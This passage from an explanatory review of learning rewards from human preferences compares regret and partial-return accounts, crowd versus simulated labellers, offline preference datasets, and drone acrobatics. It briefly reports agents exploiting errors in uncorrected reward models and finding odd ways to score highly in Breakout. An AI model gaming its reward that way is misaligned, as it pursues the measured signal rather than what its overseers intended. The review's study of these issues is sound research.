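To compare the accounts, the researchers used the true rewards to calculate each account's cross-entropy loss on the participants' answers. Each account had one adjustable number, a scale factor that controls how sharply people respond to differences. The researchers fitted it to nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each tenth had served once as the test set. The last column below converts each loss into a probability. For example, a loss of 0.573 is equivalent to giving every choice the participants made a probability of about 56%.

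| Account | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three free weights | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret fitted better, but neither account predicted individual answers well, probably in part because the pairs were deliberately difficult. "Same" answers also raise the loss, because even a perfect prediction of a tie has a loss of 0.693.

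The model in the last row combines the same three quantities as regret but fits a weight to each. When the weights are scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, regret has weights of 1 on the value at the end and −1 on the value at the start. The fitted weights were 0.94 and −0.53. Participants gave the van's final position almost as much weight as the money it had made, but only partly allowed for how good its starting position was. They may have given a van some credit for starting close to the destination.

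The researchers also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed. This did not improve the fit of any account, perhaps because the exclusions had already removed the most careless participants.

The results do not show that people were judging decisions as such. In a game without chance, the segment with lower regret is simply the one that improves the van's prospects more, counting the money it has made. Decisions and outcomes come apart only when luck is involved. For such cases the researchers use a more general definition:

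$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left[\,V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the average result of taking action $a_t$ and driving perfectly afterwards. A bet that wins $11 or loses $10 with equal probability gains 50 cents on average, so taking it is the right decision and has zero regret even when it loses. A person who judges by outcomes would rate the losing bet lower. The van game contained no bets, so it could not show whether people judge the decision or the outcome.

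Participants could also have produced much of this result by simply choosing the van that got closer to the destination. On open road, a position's value drops by $1 for each cell further from the destination, so this choice would often match the one regret predicts, even if participants never considered the best route.

### Agents trained on the answers

The researchers next hid the rewards and tried to recover them from the answers, once under each account. The learned reward had only six weights, and a planning algorithm calculated the best way to drive for it, so the results did not depend on chance differences between training runs. A score of 0 meant driving no better than random moves, 1 meant perfect driving, and the researchers counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

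With the first 1,437 answers, the reward learned under the regret account led to a score of 0.999, while the one learned under partial return led to −12.7, far worse than random driving. The failure came mostly from the choice of pairs rather than from how people judge. Almost all the pairs compared segments with the same number of moves, so the answers did not determine the zero point of the reward scale. A gain of $1 per move fit them as well as a cost of $1 per move, and if moving earns money, the best plan is to drive around forever.

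The researchers therefore collected a second round of answers to help the partial-return account. In these pairs, one segment ended the game and the other did not, or both ended it after different numbers of moves. The researchers fixed the reward after the end of the game at zero, which gave the learned rewards a zero point. This adds the assumption that people see no value in whatever happens after the game, which could be wrong if a van that finishes early can start another delivery.

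They then split all 1,812 answers into equal parts and learned a reward from each part. With about 180 answers or more per part, both accounts always led to near-optimal driving, although the regret account usually scored slightly higher. With 18 to 91 answers per part, the regret account did so more often. The difference in scores was statistically significant for parts of 36 and 91 answers but not for parts of 18 (p = 0.076). In this game, then, the better account mainly reduced the number of answers needed for near-optimal driving.

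The advantage was less consistent when the researchers tested the learned rewards on 100 new maps. With about 91 or 362 answers, partial return failed roughly twice as often as regret. With 18, 181, 906 or all 1,812 answers, the two performed similarly.

Simulated teachers produced a similar gap. The researchers generated 100 games and tested each account on answers that followed it. With 30 answers, regret led to near-optimal driving in 83 games and partial return in 73. With 3,000 answers, the figures were 96 and 91. So part of regret's advantage comes from the information in its answers, and would exist even if both accounts described their teachers equally well.

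When the researchers swapped the answers, the algorithm that assumed partial return performed better with regret-based answers than the algorithm that assumed regret did with answers based on partial return. Assuming regret could therefore be riskier when people do not judge that way. This did not worry the researchers, because their participants did not seem to follow partial return.

Regret is also harder to calculate. It depends on the best possible driving under the algorithm's current estimate of the rewards, which changes whenever that estimate changes. The researchers worked out good driving for 70 sets of rewards in advance and used the best of these as an approximation. Even so, the loss fluctuated during training, and they kept the version with the lowest loss. This was manageable on a grid of 100 cells, but they did not test it with the neural networks and simulated robots that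 most preference-learning research uses.

### What teaching the goal leaves out

All these comparisons relied on telling participants what everything in the game was worth. Without known rewards, the researchers could not have calculated regret or distinguished participants who judged differently from those who wanted something different. In an appendix, they defend the design as common in studies of algorithms that learn from human judgement. In such studies, researchers teach people a goal, or pay them to adopt it, then hide it from the algorithm and measure how well the algorithm recovers it.

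Hiding the reward makes this a fair test of the algorithm. But the study measured how people express a goal they have been given, as the Atari experiments did with their written instructions. Someone teaching a household robot has no price list and may work out what they want only while watching it. The regret account also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action. The researchers accept that this will be less true where people have less expertise; their own participants had practised the game and passed a quiz on it.

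The exclusion rules reinforced the given goal. A worker who preferred the van that hit the sheep was probably careless or confused, but the same rules would also remove real differences in taste from the data.

Participants took the van's prospects into account even though the game was a hard test for regret in two respects. The researchers designed it so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route was hard to find from most cells, so participants could not always have followed the regret account even if they had tried. The price list also made partial return very easy to calculate, by adding three small numbers.

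The choice of task probably mattered more. The researchers point out that the two accounts differ in tasks such as chess, where the reward stays constant until the end, or a race to reach a goal. The van game is much like such a race. The finding may not carry over to the walking and running tasks common in this field, where a simulated robot earns reward for its speed at every moment and people have less reason to look beyond the clip.

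### Later evidence and rival accounts

Four of the original researchers later used the same game again. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied whether training and wording can push people towards one account or the other. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The paper also describes the teaching in more detail, and those details raise a problem for the first study.

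One of their control groups is probably the original set of participants, since it consists of groups of 42 and 8 people who were recruited and paid in the same way. While learning the game, these participants saw a figure labelled "opportunity cost", which was the regret of their own driving. They were later asked, "Which shows better behavior?" The figure and the question could both have encouraged them to judge by regret.

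This can be checked with new control groups that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited through Prolific, another site for online studies. While learning the van game, these participants saw only their score so far. The researchers asked them a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" One group went on to a space game with different rewards before comparing segments. The table gives the share of answers that each account predicted correctly.

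| Control group | Participants | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van game, first group | 10 | 68.8% | 53.7% |
| Van game, second group | 9 | 69.9% | 54.8% |
| Space game | 10 | 72.9% | 60.0% |

Regret predicted preferences better than partial return in all three groups, even though these participants had seen partial return on the screen and not regret. The opportunity-cost display alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the original result. Partial return may have done badly partly because many three-move drives have the same partial return, so it predicts no preference between them. The groups were also small, no independent team was involved, and the researchers again excluded many people, including 11 of the 20 recruited for the second van group.

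The new groups cannot show whether people allow for a van's starting position, because both segments in each pair began in the same cell. The starting value cancels out, and regret becomes equivalent to the money made plus the value of the final position.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, accept that people consider what will happen after a clip ends, but object to the assumption that people predict this correctly. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure on the right of a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. The person therefore prefers a clip in which the robot heads left. An algorithm with a correct model of the grid, designed on the assumption that the person shares that model, will infer that there is something valuable on the left.

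Their alternative adds the partial return to the person's own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The algorithm learns the estimate separately from the reward, so it can attribute the strange choice to a mistaken belief. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method recovers a suitable reward if the person's goals fit some reward function and their choices between clips match their preferences about the futures they imagine. They tested it only on simulated choices.

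The van study provides little evidence on this objection, because the quiz removed most people with mistaken beliefs about the game. The study did include a simpler version of the idea, which added the money made to the true value of the final position and ignored the start. When the researchers learned rewards from the human answers, regret did as well as this version or better at every amount of data. But the fitted weight on the starting position was −0.53, about halfway between the 0 implied by the simpler version and the −1 implied by regret.

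*SP3O* (2026) proposes another intermediate account, for a method that learns from comparisons without a reward model. It assumes that viewers can imagine how the agent they are watching would continue, but not that they know the best possible play. A person could form that impression from the clips, without the lessons and practice games that the van drivers received.

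## Crowd labels compared with simulated labels on three walking tasks

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024), by Katherine Metcalf and three colleagues at Apple, examines whether results obtained with a simulated teacher carry over to human teachers. The van study's researchers taught participants the game, tested them on it and kept about a third of them. Metcalf and her colleagues instead gave people a short written description of each task and asked for 50 opinions on every pair of segments, so that a few careless answers would make little difference.

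### 280,000 answers about one robot

The robot was a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. For each task, the researchers trained agents on the reference reward, on simulated answers and on the crowd's answers, using ten random seeds. The simulated answers came from B-Pref's oracle, which always picks the segment with the higher partial return. The reward model followed a design from *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues. It learns from comparisons and also learns, without human help, how the robot's movements unfold over time.

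Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. It moved at random for the first 1,000 and then explored for 9,000 without any information about its task. The first round of questions came at step 10,000, and nine more followed at intervals of 20,000 steps, the last at step 190,000. The agents' movements before the first round didn't depend on the task. The researchers could therefore use the same pairs of segments in that round for all three tasks, and participants judged them as attempts to stand, to walk and to run.

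In every round, the software picked the 200 pairs on which several reward models disagreed most. Participants could choose either segment, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the majority answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs with a majority answer of "cannot tell", at most 27 in any round. They then trained the reward model on 100 of the remaining pairs, for a total of 1,000 labels per agent across all rounds.

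The 2,033 participants joined through an internal crowdsourcing platform and came from 46 countries in North America, Europe and Asia. They had to be able to read English, were paid for each pair and could stop at any time. The platform kept them anonymous, so the researchers did not know their age or background. Participants gave 138 answers each on average, but one gave a single answer and another gave 1,897. One country supplied 39,748 answers, about a seventh of the total.

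At 138 answers per person, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers in total. Fifty answers to every question would have made 300,000, and the paper does not explain the difference. Giving 280,000 answers would take about 310 hours at four seconds each, a typical speed for the 2017 contractors. At that speed, one person could answer 1,000 questions, the number of labels each agent used, in a little over an hour.

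### An early lead and a late deficit

The researchers divided each agent's reward by that of an agent trained on the reference reward for the same number of steps. A normalized return of 1 therefore means learning from comparisons worked as well as training on the reference reward. The first row of the table comes from a separate test in which agents trained for 20,000 steps after one round of questions. The other rows are averages over longer periods of full training runs.

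| Period | Stand, crowd | Stand, simulated | Walk, crowd | Walk, simulated | Run, crowd | Run, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Up to the last round | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After the first round, agents trained on the crowd's labels did better on all three tasks than agents trained on simulated labels. Both groups had learned from the same pool of segments, so the difference probably came from the labels. But the two groups performed about equally well on average up to step 190,000, and after that the agents trained on simulated labels did better on every task.

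The agent may have run poorly despite its score of 1.01 on running. Running takes the longest to learn, and an agent with the reference reward had probably made little progress by that stage either, which left little room for one teacher to do better than the other. The researchers concluded that the gap between human and simulated teachers is larger on easier tasks, but it was larger for walking than for standing, even though they describe standing as easy. Three tasks are too few to establish how the gap varies with difficulty.

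Late in training, the crowd's agents trailed the simulated teacher's agents by far the most on standing. They stayed at about 0.6 while the simulated teacher's agents rose to 0.96. The researchers' explanation is that people could no longer guide an agent once its behaviour resembled the target, so the reward model learned too little about the finer differences.

But the deficit appeared when the questions stopped. For the remaining 310,000 steps, more than 60% of the training, the agents relied on a reward model that no teacher was correcting. Ibarz and colleagues had found that agents can exploit the errors of such a model. The crowd's labels may have made the reward model less accurate from the start, while each new round of questions corrected its worst errors. The researchers did not test this, either by continuing the questions beyond step 190,000 or by letting the simulated teacher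 answer only the last few rounds for the crowd's agents.

The crowd's agents scored 0.80 on walking, but in the paper's example of learned walking, both of the robot's feet leave the ground, which makes it a run. The reference reward may therefore accept a run as a fairly good walk, so a high score may not mean that the agent does what someone asking for a walk had in mind.

### Matching labels and ties

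In the first round, the crowd and the simulated teacher gave the same label to 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. The simulated teacher never called a tie, so every tie from the crowd counted as a mismatch. The 58% for running may therefore be further from guessing than it looks. If a fifth of the crowd's labels for running were ties, for example, the two teachers agreed on about 73% of the pairs for which the crowd had a preference.

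Walking had the highest label agreement but also the largest difference in agent performance after the first round. Running had the lowest agreement and the smallest difference. The researchers concluded that agents can perform similarly even when their teachers often disagree. The running result is weak evidence for this, since neither teacher had much chance to produce a better agent. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) is more convincing because its drone learned a difficult manoeuvre from a person whose choices matched a reward formula only 60.7% of the time.

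The researchers suspect that ties gave the crowd its early advantage. For example, if two segments show the robot thrashing on the floor and the reference reward gives them 2.31 and 2.30 points, the simulated teacher picks the first. If the reward model had given both segments the same total, a tie would have kept the totals equal, but training on the simulated teacher's choice pushes them apart, and the model may learn to reward some accidental feature of the thrashing.

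This explanation fits the B-Pref result in which ties helped an agent learn to walk on four legs. But the Apple researchers compared the crowd only with the oracle. Lee and colleagues had already published a simulated teacher that can call ties, and it might have done as well as the crowd in the first round. If so, the early advantage would be a reason to use a better simulation rather than 50 people per question.

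### How often participants agreed with one another

Because 50 people judged every pair, the study also provides unusually detailed evidence on inter-annotator agreement. The researchers measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which allows for the fact that people sometimes give the same answer by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P$ is the fraction of all possible pairs of participants who answered the same question whose answers match. $P_e$ is the fraction that would match if everyone answered at random, with each answer as common as it was in the whole data set. Kappa is 0 when people agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

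Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Suppose, for example, that 40% of all answers favoured the left segment, 40% the right, 15% were "equal" and 5% were "cannot tell". Two participants would then give the same answer by chance 34.5% of the time. A kappa of 0.1 would mean that they gave the same answer 41% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean 64%, so they would still have disagreed on about a third of the questions in the last round.

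For individual pairs of segments, the researchers used a score that compares the votes with an even split:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}-1}\left(\frac{\lVert x \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert} - 1\right)$$

Here $x$ is the pair of vote shares for the two segments, and $u$ is an even split. The paper multiplies by $\sqrt{2}-1$ where it probably meant to divide, since multiplying would cap the score at 0.17. A split of 60 to 40 scores 0.05, 80 to 20 scores 0.40, and a unanimous vote scores 1. In the first round, most pairs scored below 0.4, so the favoured segment usually had less than about 80% of the vote.

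Agreement rose for all three tasks, but at different speeds. By the eighth round, participants agreed strongly on most standing pairs, while walking and running had about as many low agreement scores as high ones.

### Training only on the answers people agreed on

After the first round, the researchers tested whether keeping only the labels on which people agree would improve the quality of the labels. They trained agents on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement scores, the 100 with the lowest, or a random 100.

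| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Agents trained on the lowest-agreement pairs performed worst, so agreement is some indication of label quality. But a random sample worked better than the highest-agreement pairs on standing and walking. On running, the highest-agreement pairs did better by less than one standard deviation.

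Selecting labels by agreement score may have removed useful ones. If the formula counts an "equal" answer as half a vote for each segment, a pair that everyone calls "equal" gets a score of 0, the same as a pair that divides the crowd in half. Keeping only high scores would then discard the ties, which the researchers believe made the crowd's labels useful. On the standing task, this selection reduced the crowd's result to 0.55, almost the same as the simulated teacher's 0.54.

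The comparison also has practical weaknesses. Only 173 pairs remained after the researchers removed those that people could not judge, so the highest and lowest groups of 100 shared 27 pairs. Only about 30 pairs had even moderate agreement, so most of the "highest" group still divided opinion. The random result averages over different samples of 100 pairs, but the highest result comes from a single group, which could have been unusually good or bad. The researchers did not repeat the test in later rounds, when a high-agreement group would have contained many more pairs that people agreed on.

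### Did judging get harder?

One of the paper's main findings is that people find comparisons harder as the agent's behaviour approaches the target. Yet participants agreed more in the late rounds, and the researchers suggest elsewhere that this is because the task became easier. An agent that has partly learned to walk will sometimes walk and sometimes fall over, and most people can tell which is better.

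Both descriptions could be true of different questions in the same round. In the last round for walking and running, ties were about as common as clear preferences. Pairs with an obvious winner could have raised the average agreement while choosing between two good gaits remained hard. These hard comparisons may matter most for the final improvements, so rising agreement would not guarantee better guidance.

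This does not explain the results on the standing task. In the late rounds, participants agreed with one another more on standing than on the other tasks. But over all of training, their labels matched the simulated teacher's least often on standing, and the agents ended up furthest behind. If the late questions had confused people, they would probably have disagreed with one another. It seems more likely that they shared an idea of good standing that differed from the formula, or made the same visual mistakes.

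*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study of methods for writing reward formulas automatically, gives a clearer example of people agreeing with one another more than with a formula. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained agents. On the 24 clips that both rated, their ratings of whether the agent had completed its task had a rank correlation of 0.83 with each other (1 would mean that both put the clips in the same order). The correlation between the task ratings and the benchmark scores was only 0.58. For a simulated humanoid learning to walk and crawl, it was 0.26, and 70 of 73 ratings of how natural the movement looked were at the lowest point of the scale.

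Part of the problem was the humanoid's reward formula. The researchers wrote two programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place, and these scored about as well as the best trained agents. But people also have trouble seeing some of what a formula measures, such as speed, which the researchers found hard to judge from video, particularly when the gait was poor. This could also affect the walker's running task, and asking 50 people would not help if they all misjudged the speed in the same way.

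The same study tested whether ratings become less accurate as agents improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, human completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.23 on average, whether the agent's performance was poor, middling or good. This counts against the idea that good behaviour is inherently harder to judge. But both raters were authors who knew the tasks well. They also rated single clips, and someone who can tell that two agents both walk well may still be unable to say which is better.

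Close comparisons seem to be harder. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two segments better achieved a goal such as running as fast as possible. People's answers matched the reference reward less often as the segments' returns got closer.

Mu and colleagues also showed mathematically that choosing pairs on which reward models disagree, as the Apple researchers did, tends to select pairs with similar returns. Suppose one reward model overestimates the difference between two segments' returns by one point and another underestimates it by one point. If the true difference is zero, the models give the first segment a 73% and a 27% chance of being preferred. If the true difference is 5, they give it a 99.8% and a 98% chance, so they hardly disagree. In Mu and colleagues' simulation of the running walker, a teacher that guesses when the returns are too similar could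 tell apart only 24% of the pairs selected by disagreement.

This selection method could have made the Apple study's late questions harder as its reward models improved. It would not explain why participants agreed more, unless segments with similar returns still looked different. For example, one robot might stride while another shuffles at the same speed, and people would prefer the stride even if the two reference rewards were nearly equal. The researchers could have checked this by comparing agreement on pairs with large and small differences in return in each round, but the paper reports no such analysis.

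### What a majority hides

A majority of 50 people can be much more reliable than any one of them. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the better segment and their mistakes are independent, the majority picks it about 90% of the time. If each person has a 55% chance, the majority is still right about 71% of the time. So the crowd's labels could have been good in the first round despite a kappa of only 0.1. An agent trained on one participant's labels might, from the start, have done worse than one trained on simulated labels. The researchers trained no agents on one person's answers, so the study provides no direct evidence on this.

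Majority voting also treats every participant as equally reliable. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) tested an alternative that gives more weight to people it estimates to be more accurate. It estimates each person's accuracy from their pattern of agreement with the others, without knowing the correct answers. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% reported in an earlier study of real people. The weighted vote was more accurate than the simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points.

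The method requires everyone to answer every question, but the average participant in the Apple study answered only about 2% of them, so the researchers could not have applied it directly. The method also assumes that people make independent errors, and Chhan and colleagues tested it without human participants.

A vote can also hide a minority that wants something else. Chhan and colleagues trained a one-legged robot on the average of two rewards, one for moving forward quickly and one for jumping high. They then had 15 simulated users compare recordings of the robot, with eleven judging by speed and four by height. These comparisons were not used to train the robot. The two groups' answers were easy to tell apart after 25,000 training steps. By 100,000 steps, the robot had become good at both, and the faster recordings usually also showed higher jumps, so the groups stopped disagreeing.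 A similar effect could have contributed to the rise in kappa among real participants, who may have given the same answers despite having different goals.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests that crowd labels may reflect several sets of preferences at once, which its own method, designed for one teacher, could have difficulty learning.

Researchers can also pool people's answers without asking everyone the same questions. In a pilot study from *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023), six participants each answered 100 questions to teach an agent where to go in a maze. An agent trained on all their answers did better than most of the agents trained on one person's. The researchers attribute this to having more questions to choose from. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen instead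 converted people's running scores into preferences, trained a separate reward model for each person and combined the models' outputs by voting. This worked better than an expert-written reward.

Nearly all of the 280,000 answers the Apple researchers collected were repeat opinions on pairs that already had one. They could instead have collected one opinion on each of 280,000 pairs, which would have made the labels much noisier but trained the reward model on far more behaviour. Their study does not show how many opinions per pair would make the best use of a fixed number of answers.

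The ten random seeds do not make up for this. There were only enough answers for one set of questions per task, so the ten runs had to share it. Each run received a different random sample of 100 labelled pairs per round, but any two samples had at least 50 pairs in common on average. The spread between runs therefore leaves out differences between crowds and between sets of questions.

Sharing the questions may also have put the crowd's agents at a disadvantage, because most of the ten runs had to learn from questions about another agent's behaviour. A simulated teacher can answer new questions for every run at no extra cost. The paper does not report whether each simulated run had new questions, but if so, less relevant questions could explain some of the crowd agents' late deficit.

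*Decomposition and Foresight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares human and simulated teachers on a much smaller scale. The researchers built a prototype in which an agent learns its reward from a person's preferences, then ran a between-subjects study with 18 users to see how the two kinds of teacher differ in the segments they choose and in the behaviour their agents learn. The abstract does not report the results. If the users were split into two equal groups, each had nine people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 standard deviations or more.

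## Human labels for recorded robot motion and drone acrobatics

In the Apple study, people answered questions about an agent that was still learning. Many researchers instead work offline, using public collections of recorded behaviour. One of these, D4RL, contains datasets of simulated robots moving with varying skill. After people compare segments from a dataset, a reward model fitted to their choices scores every time step, and an offline learning algorithm trains a policy on the scored recordings, with no new practice in the simulator.

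Researchers can publish people's answers with their code, so other laboratories can test new algorithms on human labels without recruiting anyone. But the results in several papers may then depend on labels from the same few people.

### Labels from the authors

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) released human preference labels that later studies have reused. The labels were collected to test a new reward model. Unlike the standard model, it uses a transformer, a neural network that reads a whole sequence, so the reward for a step can depend on earlier steps, and some moments can count for more than others.

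The labellers were the paper's six authors, or some of them. They made 4,600 comparisons on twelve datasets, with 100 to 1,000 on each. The recordings showed a four-legged robot in a maze, one- and two-legged robots moving forward, and a robot arm handling a cube or a can. Segments lasted three seconds, and labellers could give a neutral answer.

The reported labelling times are hard to believe. Some datasets with 500 comparisons supposedly took no more than ten minutes, or at most 1.2 seconds to compare each pair of three-second clips, while others with only 100 comparisons took more than an hour.

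Kim and colleagues did the labelling themselves because they thought control tasks needed expert feedback. Training other people would have taken a lot of work, and answers from crowdsourcing sites can be noisy. They also cited their expertise to justify scoring the agents on the reference reward.

Yet their answers often differed from those of a simulated teacher that used this reward. In one maze example, the simulated teacher preferred a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped over, while the human labeller preferred the other robot. The written instructions told labellers to mark down a fallen robot even if it was closer to the goal, so this disagreement reflects how the researchers defined the task as well as how people judge it.

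### A hundred crowd workers

For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues instead paid about 100 crowd workers aged 18 to 45 with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research. The dataset covers 30 tasks, including D4RL robots, Atari games and simulated driving. Workers received a description of each task and five example answers with the researchers' explanations. For the Atari tasks, they also played the game for at least ten minutes.

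The researchers mixed in some questions that experts had already answered, and discarded any batch of labels whose accuracy on those questions fell below a fixed threshold. They tested this on a driving task, turning left at a junction. The example answers and the filter each improved accuracy, and the final labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time.

This shows that newcomers can learn to apply an expert's standard, but it is weak evidence of what people in general prefer. The filter, like the exclusion rules in the van study, would also remove people with different tastes, so both collections mainly record what researchers consider good behaviour.

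In five Atari games, agents trained on the crowd's labels did at least as well as agents trained on simulated labels. The largest difference was in Breakout, where the average score was 33.5 with the crowd's labels and 3.0 with simulated ones. Ibarz and colleagues had found that people did clearly worse than the simulated teacher in Breakout. The results may differ because their agents were free to discover odd ways to get high scores from the reward model, whereas offline algorithms keep an agent close to the recorded play, which in this case was fairly competent.

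### Do human labels change which method wins?

Both teams trained agents with the same offline algorithm, IQL, and used four of the same walking and hopping datasets. The table shows average scores on those four datasets, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and an expert agent scores 100.

| Labels | Standard reward model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, simulated | 79.6 | 80.1 |
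| Kim and colleagues, human | 62.4 | 83.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues, simulated | 89.1 | 85.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, human | 89.5 | 74.9 |

Kim and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older kind of sequence network. It came first with simulated labels, scoring 85.6, but with human labels it scored 71.0 and the transformer came first. A researcher who had used only simulated labels would have chosen the LSTM. Kim and colleagues warn that such tests can be misleading and call for a new benchmark.

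The warning is reasonable, but these scores are weak evidence for it. The LSTM's lead with simulated labels came entirely from one hopping dataset, on which it scored 86 (standard deviation 38) and the transformer 39 (standard deviation 29) across eight runs. Without that dataset, the transformer comes first with both kinds of label. The standard model's apparent lead with crowd labels, in the last row, also depends on a single hopping dataset, hopper-medium-replay, on which it scored 87 and the transformer 23.

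Results can vary widely even when the labels stay the same. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained the transformer again with its published code and labels. It averaged 59.7 on hopper-medium-replay, compared with 84.5 in the original paper. This 24.8-point difference is larger than most of the differences between results from human and simulated labels.

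An and colleagues also found that the type of label mattered when they combined the transformer with CQL, another offline algorithm. Those agents did much worse with simulated labels than with human ones. However, the researchers' own method had the best average with both types of label. They added 800 new comparisons for tasks that the released labels did not cover, and again did the labelling themselves.

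They left out the maze tasks because the simulator tests every agent on a single fixed goal, while the robot's goal in the recordings changes from one episode to the next. After they corrected this fault, the score of an IQL agent trained on the true reward fell from 62 to 1.5 in one maze. The original maze scores are therefore a doubtful measure of what agents learned from the labels, and nearly half of the 4,600 original comparisons concern these mazes.

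### Ten answers per dataset

Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make do with ten labelled pairs per dataset. Their method, VOTP, uses a model trained on videos of everyday human activity to measure how closely other segments resemble the labelled ones. If the segments in a new pair resemble those in a labelled pair, the new pair gets the corresponding answer. Ten answers can produce labels for up to 10,000 pairs in the walking and hopping tasks and 50,000 in the robot-arm tasks.

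The researchers compared human and simulated teachers on seven datasets. Three used the labels from Kim and colleagues, and four used new labels from four participants who did not work in robotics. Agents averaged 78.6 with the simulated teacher and 75.5 with human labels. These averages combine D4RL scores with success rates from the arm tasks. Most of the gap came from one walking dataset, walker2d-medium-expert, where agents scored 108.1 with the simulated teacher and 90.8 with human labels. Without it, the averages are 73.7 and 72.9.

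An offline agent can do fairly well without any preference labels, just by imitating good recordings. Luu and colleagues also trained agents with every reward set to zero, and these averaged 54.2 on the same seven datasets, compared with 75.5 for agents trained with ten human answers per dataset. By this measure, human labels added about 21 points and simulated labels about 24. On walker2d-medium-expert, however, the zero-reward agents scored 100.7, apparently higher than the agents with human labels.

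With only ten answers, one unusual choice makes up a tenth of the feedback, and the method may copy it to many other pairs. A different set of ten answers from the same people might have avoided the drop, but the researchers did not test this.

The comparison also leaves out hopper-medium-replay, for which the main experiments used human labels because simulated ones had failed even in large numbers. Including it would probably have helped the human average. The simulated labels' failure is puzzling, since the transformer trained by Kim and colleagues scored 94.2 with such labels on the same recordings.

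### What a few labellers can show

These studies repeat the training three to eight times per condition but do not repeat the labelling, so the spread between runs again leaves out differences between groups of labellers. Collecting more answers from the same people would not show those differences either.

Even when a few labellers all agree, their answers are weak evidence about people in general. If only 55% of people preferred a steady walk to a fast one, five randomly chosen labellers would still all prefer the steady walk about one time in twenty. The evidence is weaker still when authors label their own data, because they are not a random sample.

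Reusing published labels makes the evidence look broader than it is. If algorithms from three papers all work with the same labels, they have still been tested with only one group of labellers.

### A drone pilot's reward and its designer

The studies so far scored agents mainly on a reference reward, but that reward is a poor standard for some behaviour. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, first published in 2025, Merk, Geles and colleagues trained a drone to fly powerloops, which are repeated vertical circles. Their reward formula gives points for speed along a target circle and deducts points for drifting out of the circle's plane and for jerky commands.

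A revised version of the paper, *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, reports that the person who had designed the formula also made all the comparisons. This annotator compared 1.25-second clips of simulated flight while the agent trained, judging 1,000 of 1,064 pairs and answering "I can't tell" for the other 64. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes.

The agent first explored without any information about the task. It then learned from a reward model made up of five networks. The average of their predictions gives a segment's estimated total, $\mu$, and the spread between them gives its uncertainty, $\sigma$. In place of the Bradley-Terry formula, the researchers used

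$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the totals are 3 and 2 and each has an uncertainty of 1, the predicted chance of preferring the first segment is 76%. If each uncertainty is 0.2, the chance is above 99.9%. The agent also received a bonus for visiting situations in which the networks disagreed.

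The annotator called 76 pairs a tie. On the other 924, the annotator's choice matched the formula's result 561 times (60.7%), compared with about half expected from guessing. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the formula, because the annotator knew exactly what the task was. They suggest that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a reward for each moment.

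The 60.7% agreement is strikingly low for someone who designed the formula, but factors other than the formula's flaws could have lowered it. The software chose some pairs because the five networks disagreed about them, and such pairs tend to be closely matched. The annotator could not see how fast the drone was rotating or how much energy it used, as the researchers acknowledge, and the camera angle affected what was visible. The paper reports no test of whether the annotator would give the same answers twice. A second annotator might have agreed with the formula more or less often.

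The disagreement also makes the paper's main result harder to interpret. With simulated labels, the new method reached 88.4% of the score of an agent trained directly on the formula, compared with 55.2% for an earlier method. These figures measure how well each method recovers the formula, but not which agent the annotator would have preferred to watch.

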